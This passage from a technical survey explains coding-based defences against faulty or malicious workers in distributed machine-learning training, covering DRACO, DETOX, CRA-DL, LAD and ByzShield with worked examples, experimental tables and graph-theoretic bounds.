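Any two correct messages give the sum. For example, m₁ + m₂ = 10 and m₄ − m₃ = 10. If worker 3 sends 12 instead of 6, the three pairs without worker 3 still give 10, while the pairs with it give 13, 16 and 4. The correct sum is the value that the most pairs give.

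Trying every combination is impractical in a larger cluster. With 45 workers and q = 5, the server would have to consider more than three billion sets of 35 messages. It can find the false message more directly by checking equations that all correct messages satisfy, whatever the gradients are. In this example there are two:

- Check A: m₁ + 2m₂ − m₃ = 0
- Check B: m₂ − 2m₃ + m₄ = 0

If one worker's message is wrong by an amount e, the results of the checks depend only on e and on which worker it is:

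| Faulty worker | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e | 0 |
| 2 | 2e | e |
| 3 | −e | −2e |
| 4 | 0 | e |

When worker 3 falsely sends 12, check A gives −6 and check B gives −12. Only worker 3 can make check B's result twice check A's, so the server discards worker 3's message and computes the sum from the others.

DRACO's cyclic code applies the same idea to any number of workers, using the discrete Fourier transform, which writes a list of K numbers as a sum of K waves of different frequencies. Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that correct messages contain only K − 2q of the frequencies. The other 2q are always zero, like the two checks above. A false message is a spike at one position in the list, and a spike contains every frequency, so it shows up where there should be zeros. The server decodes the messages in five steps:

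1. It multiplies every message by the same random vector, which turns each message into a single number. A false message changes its number with probability 1.
2. It computes the 2q frequencies that should be zero. Anything it finds there comes from false messages.
3. It works out the remaining frequencies of the error. When at most q messages are false, each frequency of the error is a fixed combination of the previous q. The server finds that combination by solving q equations and then uses it to extend the sequence.
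4. It transforms the result back into a list with one number per worker. The non-zero entries mark the faulty workers.
5. It discards their messages and combines the rest, with suitable weights, into the sum of all the gradients.

The Fourier weights are complex numbers, so a message could be twice as long as an ordinary gradient. Chen and colleagues avoid this by putting half of the gradient's entries in the real part and half in the imaginary part. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, but in practice rounding leaves small values where there should be zeros, so the server needs a threshold below which it treats values as zero.

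The cyclic code identifies every worker that sent a false message, but only if at most q workers did so. Suppose workers 1 and 4 in the example are both faulty and add 6 and 12 to their messages. Check A now gives 6 and check B gives 12, so the server identifies worker 3, which is honest, as faulty. The three messages it keeps are consistent with one another, and every pair of them gives a sum of 16 instead of 10.

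### The lower bound and the value of exactness

Chen and colleagues proved that at least 2q + 1 workers must hold each file for the server to recover the exact sum no matter what any q workers send. This bound applies however the workers combine their gradients and however the server decodes the messages, so weighted combinations reduce traffic but not computation.

The theorem applies only when the server must recover the sum from a single set of messages, so it does not cover a server that can request more copies after a disagreement or compute a gradient itself.

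With these copies, the server gets the same sum in every round as it would with no faulty workers, so it makes the same updates and reaches the same final model, apart from rounding. Any existing proof that the training method converges therefore still applies. Robust aggregation changes the update, so it needs a new proof for each training method, often under assumptions that neural networks do not satisfy, such as convexity, which guarantees that every local minimum is a global one. DRACO works with any method that needs only a sum over the data, including accelerated and variance-reduced forms of gradient descent.

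The guarantee holds separately in each round, so different workers may be faulty in different rounds. It also doesn't depend on how the data differ between files.

### Experiments with 45 workers

Chen and colleagues tested DRACO on Amazon's cloud with 45 workers and one server. In each round, 1, 3 or 5 randomly chosen workers sent either the true gradient multiplied by −100 or a vector whose entries were all −100. They compared DRACO with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the workers' vectors. They trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and classify film reviews, and a larger one, ResNet-18, to classify photographs.

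Both versions of DRACO reached a given accuracy sooner than the geometric median did in every comparison:

| Task | Speed-up with groups | Speed-up with the cyclic code |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.2 to 6.1 times | 1.9 to 4.8 times |
| Photographs | 2.6 to 5.5 times | 2.0 to 4.4 times |
| Film reviews | 5.4 to 19 times | 4.2 to 13 times |

On the photographs, the geometric median never reached 90% accuracy under the reversed-gradient attack, even with only one faulty worker, while DRACO reached it with five. Plain averaging sometimes failed to converge with one faulty worker.

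The time per round for a much larger network, ResNet-152, shows where the speed-up came from. These are the figures in seconds for five faulty workers sending the constant vector:

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |
| DRACO, groups | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
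| DRACO, cyclic code | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75.0 |

Most of the running time with the geometric median went on calculating the median itself, so the results show only that DRACO was faster than one slow rule. It might not beat a quicker rule such as the coordinate-wise median, which was not tested.

DRACO took about 13 times as long as plain averaging to compute the gradients, but a whole round took only 2.3 times as long with the group assignment, because communication took up most of the round. Without copies, each worker processed only four images per round and then sent a vector with an entry for every model parameter. In a system that spends most of its time computing gradients, the slowdown would be much closer to the number of copies.

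In a further test with 15 workers, Chen and colleagues raised the number of faulty workers from one to seven, and the time to reach 70% accuracy did not increase significantly. With seven faulty workers, each gradient must be computed 2q + 1 = 15 times, so every worker processed the entire batch. They suggest that communication still took most of the time, which would explain why the extra computation made little difference.

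The theorem for the group assignment requires K to be a multiple of 2q + 1, but the main test does not always meet this condition. It used K = 45, which is a multiple of 3 but not of 7 or 11, so the groups for three and five faulty workers cannot all have had the prescribed size.

### Eleven copies for five faulty workers

Protecting against five faulty workers requires 11 copies of every gradient. In a cluster of 45 workers, each one then processes about a quarter of the batch. If computation is the bottleneck, the whole cluster processes only as much data as four unprotected machines would in the same time.

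That may be acceptable if q is small and fixed. Chen and colleagues argue that a constant number of malicious workers is the realistic case, and concede that median-based rules can tolerate a much larger number. If the number of faulty workers grows in proportion to the cluster, adding machines stops helping. If one worker in ten may be faulty, a cluster of 1,000 needs 201 copies of each gradient and does the work of just under five machines. A cluster of 10,000 also does the work of just under five.

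Chen and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether the server needs the exact sum, since slightly inexact updates often do no noticeable harm. A method that only approximates the sum might need less computation or tolerate more failures.

### Encoding the data instead of the gradients

For some simpler models, exact recovery takes far less work. *Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization* (Data, Song and Diggavi, 2019) studies generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, whose prediction for an example x depends only on x·w, the sum of the example's features weighted by the parameters w. Training them consists mostly of multiplying a fixed table of data by a changing vector, so the server can add redundancy to the table before training starts.

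Suppose there are four workers, one of which may be faulty, and two examples, x₁ and x₂. The server sends x₁ to worker 1, x₂ to worker 2, x₁ + x₂ to worker 3 and x₁ + 2x₂ to worker 4. Each worker multiplies its input by w. If x₁·w = 3 and x₂·w = 5, the correct answers are 3, 5, 8 and 13. If worker 3 returns 9 instead of 8, the other three answers are still consistent, since 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, but any set of three that includes the 9 is not. The server can therefore reject worker 3's answer.

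In this example, the workers perform four multiplications in total, compared with two without protection and six if three workers processed each example separately. Each example still affects three workers' answers, the number that DRACO's lower bound requires, but the workers need fewer than six multiplications because a worker with x₁ + x₂ handles both examples in one. This doesn't work for a neural network, because its gradient for x₁ + x₂ is not the sum of its gradients for x₁ and x₂.

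In the full method, the server turns each block of K − 2q rows of data into K coded rows, one for each worker. Computing a gradient then takes two rounds of messages. Let X be the table of data, with one row per example. In the first round, the workers multiply their coded rows of X by the parameters w, and the server corrects the errors to recover X·w. The server uses X·w and the known labels to calculate a number for each example that sets how strongly it should change the parameters. In the second round, the workers multiply a coded version of the transposed table by these numbers, and the server corrects the errors again to obtain the exact gradient. The server locates faulty workers much as DRACO's cyclic code does, by checking equations that only errors can violate.

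The workers store two coded tables, so the total storage is about 2K/(K − 2q) times the size of the original data. Data and colleagues compare this with DRACO in the last two cases below, and the first applies the same formulas to DRACO's own test cluster:

| Workers (K) | Faulty workers (q) | Copies in DRACO | Storage with encoded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 150 | 50 | 101 | 6 |
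| 1,000 | 100 | 201 | 2.5 |

If the proportion of faulty workers stays the same, this overhead doesn't grow with the cluster, so adding machines still helps. It rises steeply only when close to half of the workers may be faulty. With 22 faulty workers out of 45, it reaches 90, twice the 45 copies that DRACO would need.

Preparing the coded data takes 2q + 1 times as long as simply distributing the data, but the server only does this once and can add new examples later with the same amount of work per example. The server also does more decoding in each step than in DRACO, especially when there are many more examples than parameters.

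Data and colleagues also have a version for neural networks and other models. The server picks an example at random, collects coded pieces of it from the workers, reconstructs the example and computes the gradient. This protects the stored data against faulty workers, but the server does all the gradient computation, which distributed training is supposed to share among the workers.

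## Fewer copies combined with robust aggregation (2019 to 2025)

Exact recovery needs 2q + 1 copies because the server must get the correct gradient for every file, whichever workers are faulty. If an occasional wrong gradient is acceptable, a few copies can remove most of the errors and robust aggregation can limit the damage from the rest. Rajput, Wang and colleagues combined these two defences in *DETOX* (2019). Three of them had worked on DRACO.

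### A vote in each group, then a robust rule

DETOX uses the group assignment with an odd number of copies, r, which can be as low as three:

1. Before training, the server divides the K workers at random into K/r groups. It keeps these groups for the whole run.
2. In each round, every group gets a different part of the batch, and each member returns the average gradient for that part.
3. The server takes a majority vote in each group. If no vector has a majority, it uses a vector of zeros.
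4. It sorts the K/r winning vectors into a few larger sets and averages each set.
5. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to these averages and updates the model with the result.

As in DRACO, traffic doesn't grow. The averaging in step 4 reduces the random noise in the vectors and leaves the robust rule far fewer vectors to compare, which saves time. But one wrong vector spoils the average of its whole set, so the vote has to remove nearly all the errors first.

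### The chance of a faulty majority

A group can produce a wrong vector only if more than half of its members are faulty. Let p be the share of faulty workers in the cluster, and treat each member of a group of three as faulty with probability p. Two members are faulty and one is honest with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any of the three can be the honest one. All three are faulty with probability p³. The chance of a faulty majority is therefore

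3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.1, this is 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028, so three copies cut the share of wrong vectors from 10% to at most 2.8%.

Larger groups need more faulty members for a majority, so the chance keeps falling. The last column of this table gives the expected number of groups with a faulty majority in a cluster of 1,000 workers, 100 of them faulty:

| Copies (r) | Chance if 10% are faulty | Chance if 30% are faulty | Expected number among 1,000 workers |
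|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 100 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 21.6% | 9 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 16.3% | 1.7 |
| 7 | 0.27% | 12.6% | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.09% | 9.9% | 0.1 |

When 10% of workers are faulty, every two additional copies cut the chance of a wrong vector to about a third. Seven copies usually leave no wrong vectors, whereas exact recovery would need 201 copies. When 30% of workers are faulty, the chance falls much more slowly as copies are added, and when 50% are faulty, additional copies make no difference.

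### What the theorem requires

Rajput and colleagues proved that the expected number of groups with a faulty majority falls exponentially with r, provided that the share of faulty workers is below some constant. An appendix to the preprint, *DETOX* (2019), gives the figures. If r is at least 5, K is at least 2r and p is below 1/40, the expected number is at most

(2q/r) · (40p(1 − p))^((r − 1)/2).

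The limit of 1/40 is much stricter than the calculation above suggests. At p = 0.1, the inner bracket equals 3.6, so the bound grows with r even though the true chance falls. The proof rounds up by a wide margin at several steps, and Rajput and colleagues state that they did not try to optimise the constants.

A second result is that if p is at most 1/80 and r is at least 3 + 2 log₂ q, the expected number of groups with a faulty majority is at most one. An unlucky draw can produce more, but with 99% probability there are no more than 14. The number of copies needed therefore grows with the logarithm of q. For 12 faulty workers among 1,000, DETOX needs 11 copies and exact recovery needs 25. For 1,250 among 100,000, DETOX needs 25 and exact recovery needs 2,501.

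The paper also bounds the error of the final update. Even with no faulty workers, the average over a random batch of b examples differs from the gradient over the whole dataset by roughly σ/√b, where σ measures how much the gradients of single examples vary. DETOX's error is of the same order, apart from a logarithmic factor, and does not grow with cluster size. However, for the geometric median, the proof that the bound holds with probability 1 − 2δ requires at least 128 ln(1/δ) sets in step 4. For δ = 0.01 that is about 590 sets, so the guarantee applies only to clusters of several thousand workers or more.

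### Why the faulty workers must be random

These probabilities come from the server's random choice of groups and hold only if that choice is independent of which workers are faulty. Rajput and colleagues therefore assume a fixed set of faulty workers, which is reasonable for broken hardware. Machines that share a power supply may fail together, but random grouping usually puts them in different groups. However, an attacker who sees the groups before choosing which workers to corrupt can pick enough workers in the same groups to form majorities there. Researchers later designed assignments to reduce this weakness.

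Because the groups never change, the initial random assignment of workers determines how well the vote works for the entire run. With 45 workers, 5 of them faulty, and groups of three, there is a 60% chance that no group has a faulty majority, in which case the vote removes every error in every round. The chance that one group has a faulty majority is 37%, and the chance that two do is 3%. A group with a faulty majority can return wrong vectors throughout training.

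### Experiments with DETOX

Rajput and colleagues tested exactly this configuration on Amazon's cloud. At 11%, the share of faulty workers was well above the theorem's limit. Each worker processed 96 images per round instead of 32. They trained two networks to classify small photographs: ResNet-18 with 10 classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and VGG13-BN with 100 (CIFAR-100). Besides the coordinate-wise median, they used Multi-Krum, which averages several vectors with good Krum scores, and Bulyan, a stricter rule that builds on Krum. Under the ALIE attack, the networks reached these accuracies:

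| Robust rule | ResNet-18, rule alone | ResNet-18, with DETOX | VGG13-BN, rule alone | VGG13-BN, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |

The ALIE attack keeps its false gradients within the normal variation between honest ones. Honest workers in the same group return identical gradients, so a faulty worker grouped with two honest ones has no influence.

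Against the weaker reversed-gradient attack, all the rules worked without the vote, and DETOX mainly made training faster. It allowed Multi-Krum and Bulyan to reach a given accuracy about twice as fast, and the median about 5 times as fast on ResNet-18 and 10 to 12 times as fast on VGG13-BN. The workers took longer to compute their gradients, but the server spent much less time combining them. Communication was also faster, because the workers finished at different times and competed less for the network.

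The reported accuracy is probably somewhat higher than it would be in ordinary use, where the server would not know which attack to expect. For the median, the researchers averaged the 15 winning vectors in five sets of three under one attack and three sets of five under the other, using whichever gave the best results. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each attack.

### Votes on signs

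Robust rules and voting also work with signSGD, a training method in which each worker sends only the sign of each gradient entry and the server takes a majority vote for each entry. When faulty workers sent −1 for every entry, DETOX raised accuracy from 34.9% to 78.8% on ResNet-18 and from 2.1% to 40.4% on VGG13-BN.

Sohn, Han and colleagues (2019) designed assignments specifically for this method in *Election Coding for Distributed Learning*. Each worker takes a majority vote over the signs from its files and sends the winning sign, and the server then takes a majority vote over the signs it receives. In the random version, every worker receives each file with a fixed probability. An average of two or three copies gave much better accuracy than no redundancy, but the guarantee requires more. In one of the paper's examples, with 40 workers and a fifth of them faulty, the formula requires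 each worker to process about 24 of the 40 files to keep the chance of a wrong sign below 1%.

A second version uses a fixed pattern and always gives the same majority as the full set of correct signs. With 15 workers, 3 of them faulty, nine workers must each process every file, and the average load is about 10 files per worker. DRACO needs only 7 copies of each file for the same number of faulty workers. Guaranteeing the exact majority takes this much redundancy because one changed vote can flip a close majority, and the single sign a worker sends doesn't show how close its own vote was.

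### Making honest messages more alike

DETOX relies on honest workers returning identical vectors. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025) dropped that requirement. In its method, CRA-DL, workers hold different but overlapping sets of files, so their messages are similar rather than equal.

Suppose four files have the gradients 0, 4, 8 and 12, with an average of 6. If each worker processes one file, the honest messages range from 0 to 12. If the files are arranged in a circle and each worker sends the average of two neighbouring files, the messages are 2, 6, 10 and 6. With three files each, they range from 4 to 8, and with all four, every worker sends 6. The average of the messages is 6 in every case. A robust aggregation rule can do better when the honest messages lie close together, because a faulty worker has less room to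 send a harmful message that still looks normal.

In CRA-DL, the server spreads the files so that any two workers share about the same number of them, l²/f, where f is the total number of files and l is the number each worker holds. Each worker computes the gradients of its files, divides each one by the number of workers that hold the file, and sends the sum. This keeps files with more copies from counting for more. The server then applies a robust rule, such as the median, directly to the workers' messages, without voting or decoding.

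A 2026 follow-up by Li and colleagues, called LAD, shows how quickly honest workers' messages converge as the load grows. It uses the cyclic assignment with as many files as workers, and the server reshuffles the files and the workers' places in every round. The expected squared distance between an honest message and the overall average is then at most (K − l)/(l(K − 1)) times the bound for single files, where K is the number of workers and l is the load. With 100 workers, that is at most 9% for a load of 10 and 4% for a load of 20. Reshuffling also makes the result depend less on luck. The same workers may be faulty in every round, as long as the attacker doesn't choose them after seeing the new assignment. However, reshuffling requires every worker to store the whole dataset.

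### A bounded error

Neither method recovers the exact gradient. According to the theorem for CRA-DL, training approaches an error that depends on how much the gradients differ between files, how good the robust rule is, and the share of files that each worker does not process. The error falls as each worker processes more files, but if the files' gradients differ, it reaches zero only when every worker processes all of them.

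The theorem also requires each worker to process a minimum share of the files, which depends on how many workers are faulty. With the trimmed mean, any share is enough if 5% of the workers are faulty, but each worker must process more than about 62% of the files if 20% are faulty. In the experiments with 20% faulty, the workers processed only 4% or 10% of the files, so the evidence for the method at practical loads is experimental.

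One of these experiments trained a linear regression model on 1,000 examples with 100 workers. Each worker processed 40 examples, so each example had four copies on average. With 10 faulty workers, the model learned almost as fast as it did without an attack. Li, Xiao and Skoglund compare this with the 110 examples per worker, or 11 copies, needed for exact recovery. The 11 copies (q + 1, where q is the number of faulty workers) are enough only if the server can compute some gradients itself. Otherwise, exact recovery needs 21 copies. The data in this test all came from the same distribution, which favours an approximate method.

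With 20 faulty workers, CRA-DL learned faster than a server that was given a list of the faulty workers and ignored them. Ignoring a worker also discards its data if no other worker has a copy.

A harder test used handwritten digits, with only one kind of digit in each file. The median alone did worse than the plain average on this test, even though a fifth of the workers were malicious. CRA-DL with ten copies did best. All these tests used the reversed-gradient attack. ALIE would be a more demanding test, because honest messages still differ somewhat.

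### Exact or approximate recovery

The follow-up includes a direct comparison with DRACO on linear regression, with 20 faulty workers out of 100. DRACO learned best, but LAD came very close with about half as much computation. The main experiments used these numbers of copies:

| Experiment | Workers | Faulty workers | Copies used | Copies for exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETOX, photographs | 45 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
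| CRA-DL, regression | 100 | 10 | 4 | 21 |
| CRA-DL, digits | 100 | 20 | 10 | 41 |
| LAD, regression | 100 | 20 | 20 | 41 |

Approximate methods can also shorten the workers' messages. In a version of LAD with compression, workers sent 30 randomly chosen entries of each 100-entry vector, and the method still worked with three copies. DRACO cannot use such compression because its decoding needs the full messages.

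With fewer copies, an operator can no longer be sure that training will end as it would have without faulty workers. The remaining error depends on the data, the attack and the robust rule, and the operator fully controls only the rule. Exact recovery from a single faulty worker takes only three copies, as many as DETOX used, so an approximate method saves little in that case.

Outside training, *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) studies how far adding workers can reduce the error of an approximate method. A server needs the values of a smooth function at several inputs. It draws a smooth curve through the inputs and gives each worker a different point on it. The workers compute the function at their points, and the server fits a second smooth curve to their results to estimate the values it needs. A wrong result within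 a limited range can shift this second curve only slightly, because the curve cannot bend sharply enough to reach it. More smoothing reduces the influence of wrong results but also makes the curve follow the correct ones less closely.

With the best balance, the squared error is at most of the order of (q/K)^(6/5). This bound falls by a factor of 16 if the cluster grows from 1,000 to 10,000 workers while the number of faulty workers stays at 10, but it doesn't fall if the share of faulty workers stays the same. *General Coded Computing* (2025), an earlier paper on the approach, sketches a proof that when the share is constant, the error from this kind of curve fitting cannot approach zero as the cluster grows.

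### Filtering without identification

None of these methods identifies the faulty workers. In CRA-DL and LAD, honest workers send different messages, so a difference is not evidence of a fault. In DETOX, workers with the same data can disagree, but the server uses these disagreements only to choose a vector.

It could not safely exclude every worker that loses a vote either. Suppose that 10% of the workers are faulty and always send the same wrong vector, and that a group of three splits two to one. The outvoted worker is faulty with 90% probability, but with 10% probability it is the only honest member of the group, and excluding it would leave two faulty workers in place. Comparing their results with those of workers outside the group could expose them, but in a group assignment, workers in different groups share no files.

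## Designing the assignment as a graph (2020 to 2021)

DETOX's random groups offer no protection against an attacker who sees them before he chooses which workers to take over. To control a group's vote, he needs only (r + 1)/2 of its members when the number of copies r is odd. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy designed ByzShield to resist this attack. They calculated that an attacker with q workers can win the vote in ⌊2q/(r + 1)⌋ groups, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each group processes a share r/K of the batch, so the distortion fraction is

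⌊2q/(r + 1)⌋ · r/K.

In a cluster of 15 workers split into five groups of three, an attacker who controls two workers in each of two groups distorts 40% of the batch. If the four workers were chosen at random, the expected share would be about 15%. Without redundancy, each worker would process a fifteenth of the batch, and four faulty workers could corrupt only 27% of it. This assignment therefore triples the computation and leaves the cluster more exposed to this attacker.

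No other assignment with three copies of each file could let the attacker distort more files. He needs two of a file's three copies to distort it, so he wastes a copy whenever one of his workers holds a file that two honest workers also hold. In the group attack he wastes no copies, because his two workers in a group have exactly the same files.

### Making the attacker waste copies

A better assignment spreads the faulty workers' copies over as many different files as possible. Suppose q faulty workers hold N different files between them. They compute ql copies, where l is the load. One copy of each file accounts for N of these, which leaves ql − N. A distorted file needs (r + 1)/2 faulty copies, or (r − 1)/2 in addition to the first, so the number of distorted files is at most

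(ql − N) / ((r − 1)/2).

With three copies of each file, this is ql − N. For example, three workers with five files each compute 15 copies in total. The attacker can distort at most three files if these copies cover 12 different files, and none if they cover 15.

In the bipartite graph of workers and files, N is the number of files connected to the faulty workers. A graph has good expansion if every small enough set of points has many neighbours. Designers can't know in advance which workers will be faulty, so to limit the attacker they should look for a graph with good expansion.

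### An assignment from Latin squares

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy's main example has 15 workers and 25 files, with five files per worker and three copies of each file. The files form a five-by-five grid, and the workers form three teams of five, called a, b and c here. Each team processes the whole batch once, so every file goes to one worker from each team.

To divide the files within a team, the server uses a Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column. With rows and columns numbered from 0 to 4, the file in row i and column j goes to worker i + j of team a, worker 2i + j of team b and worker 3i + j of team c. If a number is above 4, the server takes the remainder after dividing by five. This table shows the three workers that hold each file:

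| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | a0 b0 c0 | a1 b1 c1 | a2 b2 c2 | a3 b3 c3 | a4 b4 c4 |
| Row 1 | a1 b2 c3 | a2 b3 c4 | a3 b4 c0 | a4 b0 c1 | a0 b1 c2 |
| Row 2 | a2 b4 c1 | a3 b0 c2 | a4 b1 c3 | a0 b2 c4 | a1 b3 c0 |
| Row 3 | a3 b1 c4 | a4 b2 c0 | a0 b3 c1 | a1 b4 c2 | a2 b0 c3 |
| Row 4 | a4 b3 c2 | a0 b4 c3 | a1 b0 c4 | a2 b1 c0 | a3 b2 c1 |

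Two workers from the same team never share a file, because each file goes to only one worker per team. Two workers from different teams share exactly one. For a0 and b3, for example, the shared file must satisfy i + j = 0 and 2i + j = 3. Subtracting the equations gives i = 3, and then j = 2, again ignoring multiples of five. Mathematicians call Latin squares with this property mutually orthogonal.

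There are at most l − 1 mutually orthogonal squares of side l. If l is a power of a prime, similar formulas produce all l − 1, so each file can have up to l − 1 copies. In general, there are K = rl workers and f = l² files.

The number of files an attacker with three workers can distort depends on which workers he controls. If he controls a0, b0 and c0, all three share the same file, and he can distort only that one. With a0, a1 and b0, he can distort two. With a0, b0 and c1, each pair shares a different file, so he can distort three: those in row 0, column 0; row 3, column 2; and row 1, column 3.

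He can't do better with three workers. They form only three pairs, and each pair shares at most one file, so their 15 copies cover at least 12 different files. Zumbrägel (2024), in *Pseudoredundancy for the Bit-Flipping Algorithm*, uses the same count in the theory of error-correcting codes. If t lines each contain c points and no two lines meet more than once, they cover at least ct − t(t − 1)/2 points.

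### Measuring overlap with an eigenvalue

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy used a more general bound from spectral graph theory, which studies graphs through the eigenvalues of their matrices. The bound applies to any assignment with equal loads and equal numbers of copies.

Dividing every entry of the worker-file matrix H by √(lr) gives the normalised matrix

A = H / √(lr).

In the product AAᵀ, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A, the entry for workers i and j is the number of files they share, divided by lr. It is also the probability of getting from worker i to worker j by picking one of i's l files at random, then one of that file's r holders at random (possibly i again).

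An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only scales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue of AAᵀ is always 1, and its eigenvector has the same number for every worker. If the token is equally likely to be at every worker, it remains so after the move. The second-largest eigenvalue, μ₁, measures how much of the unevenness in a distribution can remain after one move. The lower μ₁ is, the faster the token spreads through the cluster.

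In a group assignment the token cannot leave its group, so μ₁ = 1. With the three Latin squares, a token at a0 has a one-in-three chance of returning to a0. Otherwise it is equally likely to land on any worker in teams b and c. One move therefore evens out all differences between the teams and reduces differences within a team to a third of their size, which gives μ₁ = 1/3. With r squares, μ₁ = 1/r.

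The lemma that connects this eigenvalue with expansion gives a lower limit on the number of different files that any q workers hold:

N ≥ (ql/r) / (μ₁ + (1 − μ₁) · q/K).

Zumbrägel attributes an equivalent bound to a 1984 paper by R. M. Tanner. *Fast algorithms for general spin systems on bipartite expanders* (2020) includes a proof for bipartite graphs that begins by counting each point's neighbours in the chosen set. For workers and files, the argument runs as follows:

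1. For each file, let u be the number of faulty workers that hold it. These numbers add up to ql over all files, and N of them are not zero.
2. The sum of the squares u² is smallest when the copies are spread evenly over the N files, so it is at least (ql)²/N.
3. That sum divided by qlr is the chance that a token starting at a random faulty worker ends at a faulty worker.
4. This chance is at most μ₁ + (1 − μ₁) · q/K. Perfect mixing would make it q/K, and the eigenvalue limits how far above q/K it can rise.
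5. Combining steps 2 to 4 and solving for N gives the lemma.

For three faulty workers in the 15-worker example, ql/r = 5 and the denominator is 1/3 + 2/3 × 3/15 = 7/15. The workers must hold at least 5 ÷ (7/15) ≈ 10.71 different files, so they can distort at most 15 − 10.71 ≈ 4.29. This limits them to four whole files, although the true maximum is three.

In the attack with a0, b0 and c1, the difference comes from step 2. Step 4 loses nothing, because a token starting at one of these workers has exactly a 7/15 chance of ending at one of them. Step 2 allows for the copies being spread evenly over the files, but here three files have two faulty holders and nine have one.

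The lemma also applies to the earlier example in which seven workers and seven files produced two sets of suspects. That assignment forms the smallest projective plane, a system of points and lines in which any two lines meet at exactly one point. Zumbrägel's formula for such planes gives it a second eigenvalue of 2/9 after normalisation. With three faulty workers, the lemma limits the number of distorted files to at most 3.6, and the attack described earlier distorted three.

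### The damage from more faulty workers

To find the true maximum, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy tried every possible choice of faulty workers in the 15-worker cluster. They compared the results with the eigenvalue bound, the attack on groups, and a cluster without redundancy:

| Faulty workers | Files distorted (of 25) | Eigenvalue bound | Latin squares | Groups of three | No redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
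| 2 | 1 | 2.11 | 4% | 20% | 13% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.29 | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 5 | 6.96 | 20% | 40% | 27% |
| 5 | 8 | 10.00 | 32% | 40% | 33% |
| 6 | 12 | 13.33 | 48% | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | 14 | 16.90 | 56% | 60% | 47% |

On average over these six cases, the attacker distorts 36% fewer files than with groups. The reduction is 80% with two faulty workers but only 7% with seven.

Counting pairs of faulty workers explains most of the second column. Distorting a file takes two faulty workers from different teams, and no two workers share more than one file, so the attacker can't distort more files than he has such pairs. He gets the most pairs by dividing his workers evenly among the teams. Six workers, two from each team, form 12 pairs and can distort 12 files. Seven workers form 16 pairs but can distort only 14 files, because at least one file has three faulty holders, which uses three pairs to distort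 one file.

In general, q workers spread across three teams form at most q²/3 such pairs. For any cluster with three copies assigned by Latin squares, this limit is lower than the eigenvalue bound when fewer than half of the workers are faulty. The eigenvalue bound is still useful for assignments with less regular overlaps, where counting pairs is harder.

If p = q/K is the share of faulty workers, the pair count implies a distortion fraction of at most 3p². When a tenth of the workers are faulty, this limit is 3%, compared with as much as 15% in groups of three and 10% without redundancy. Random faults in a large cluster would distort 2.8% on average, as calculated for DETOX, so an attacker who knows the assignment can distort only slightly more than random faults would.

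Latin squares have no advantage on average against random faults, just as the two patterns for six workers did equally well. With three random faulty workers out of 15, the expected fraction is 8% with either Latin squares or groups, but the worst outcome is 12% with Latin squares and 20% with groups.

The table also shows that from six faulty workers onwards, an attacker does more damage to the Latin-square assignment than to a cluster without copies. Without copies, he corrupts only the share of the batch that his workers process. With three copies, two of his workers can outvote an honest one, and once he has enough workers, most of the data they process is also assigned to another of his workers. The limit of 3p² is below p only if p is less than a third, which is five of the 15 workers.

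### Ramanujan graphs

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy also built assignments from Ramanujan graphs, whose second eigenvalue is close to the smallest possible for a large graph with the same number of lines at each point. Burnwal, Sinha and Vidyasagar (2019), in *New and Explicit Constructions of Unbalanced Ramanujan Bipartite Graphs*, define the bipartite version using singular values, the square roots of the eigenvalues of HHᵀ. In the notation for workers and files, the second-largest singular value of H must be no more than

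√(l − 1) + √(r − 1).

If l and r stay fixed while the graph grows without limit, the second singular value cannot stay below this value by a fixed margin, although it can in small graphs. For l = 5 and r = 3, the limit is 3.41 and the second singular value of the Latin-square assignment is √5, or 2.24, so that assignment is also a Ramanujan graph.

Burnwal and colleagues cite results showing that almost all large random graphs with fixed l and r also come close to the limit. An operator could try a random assignment, but without a guarantee for a cluster of 15 workers. Burnwal and colleagues instead give an explicit construction, which starts with a prime number s and an s × s table P that shifts a list of s items by one place. They arrange powers of P in s rows and m columns of blocks, with P to the power ij in row i and column j, counting from zero.

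If m is smaller than s, each column of the finished table represents a worker and each row represents a file. There are ms workers and s² files. Each worker receives s files and each file goes to m workers, just as with m Latin squares of side s. For s = 5 and m = 3, file k in block row i goes to worker k of one team, worker k − i of another and worker k − 2i of the third, with worker numbers again taken modulo 5.

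These formulas describe the Latin-square assignment with the workers and files renamed. Numbering the files so that k = 3i + j turns the three workers into 3i + j, 2i + j and i + j, which are the rules for teams c, b and a. Renaming does not change which workers share a file, so the eigenvalues must be the same. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy treated the two assignments as different in general, but they found the same eigenvalues for both, and their exhaustive search gave the same maximum damage.

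The recipe produces new assignments when m is at least s. The rows then stand for workers and the columns for files. There are s² workers and ms files, each worker processes m files, and each file has s copies. With s = m = 5, there are 25 workers and 25 files, and each file has five copies, while five-by-five Latin squares allow at most four. The workers again form teams of five. Two workers from different teams share one file, and two from the same team share none. The second eigenvalue is 1/5.

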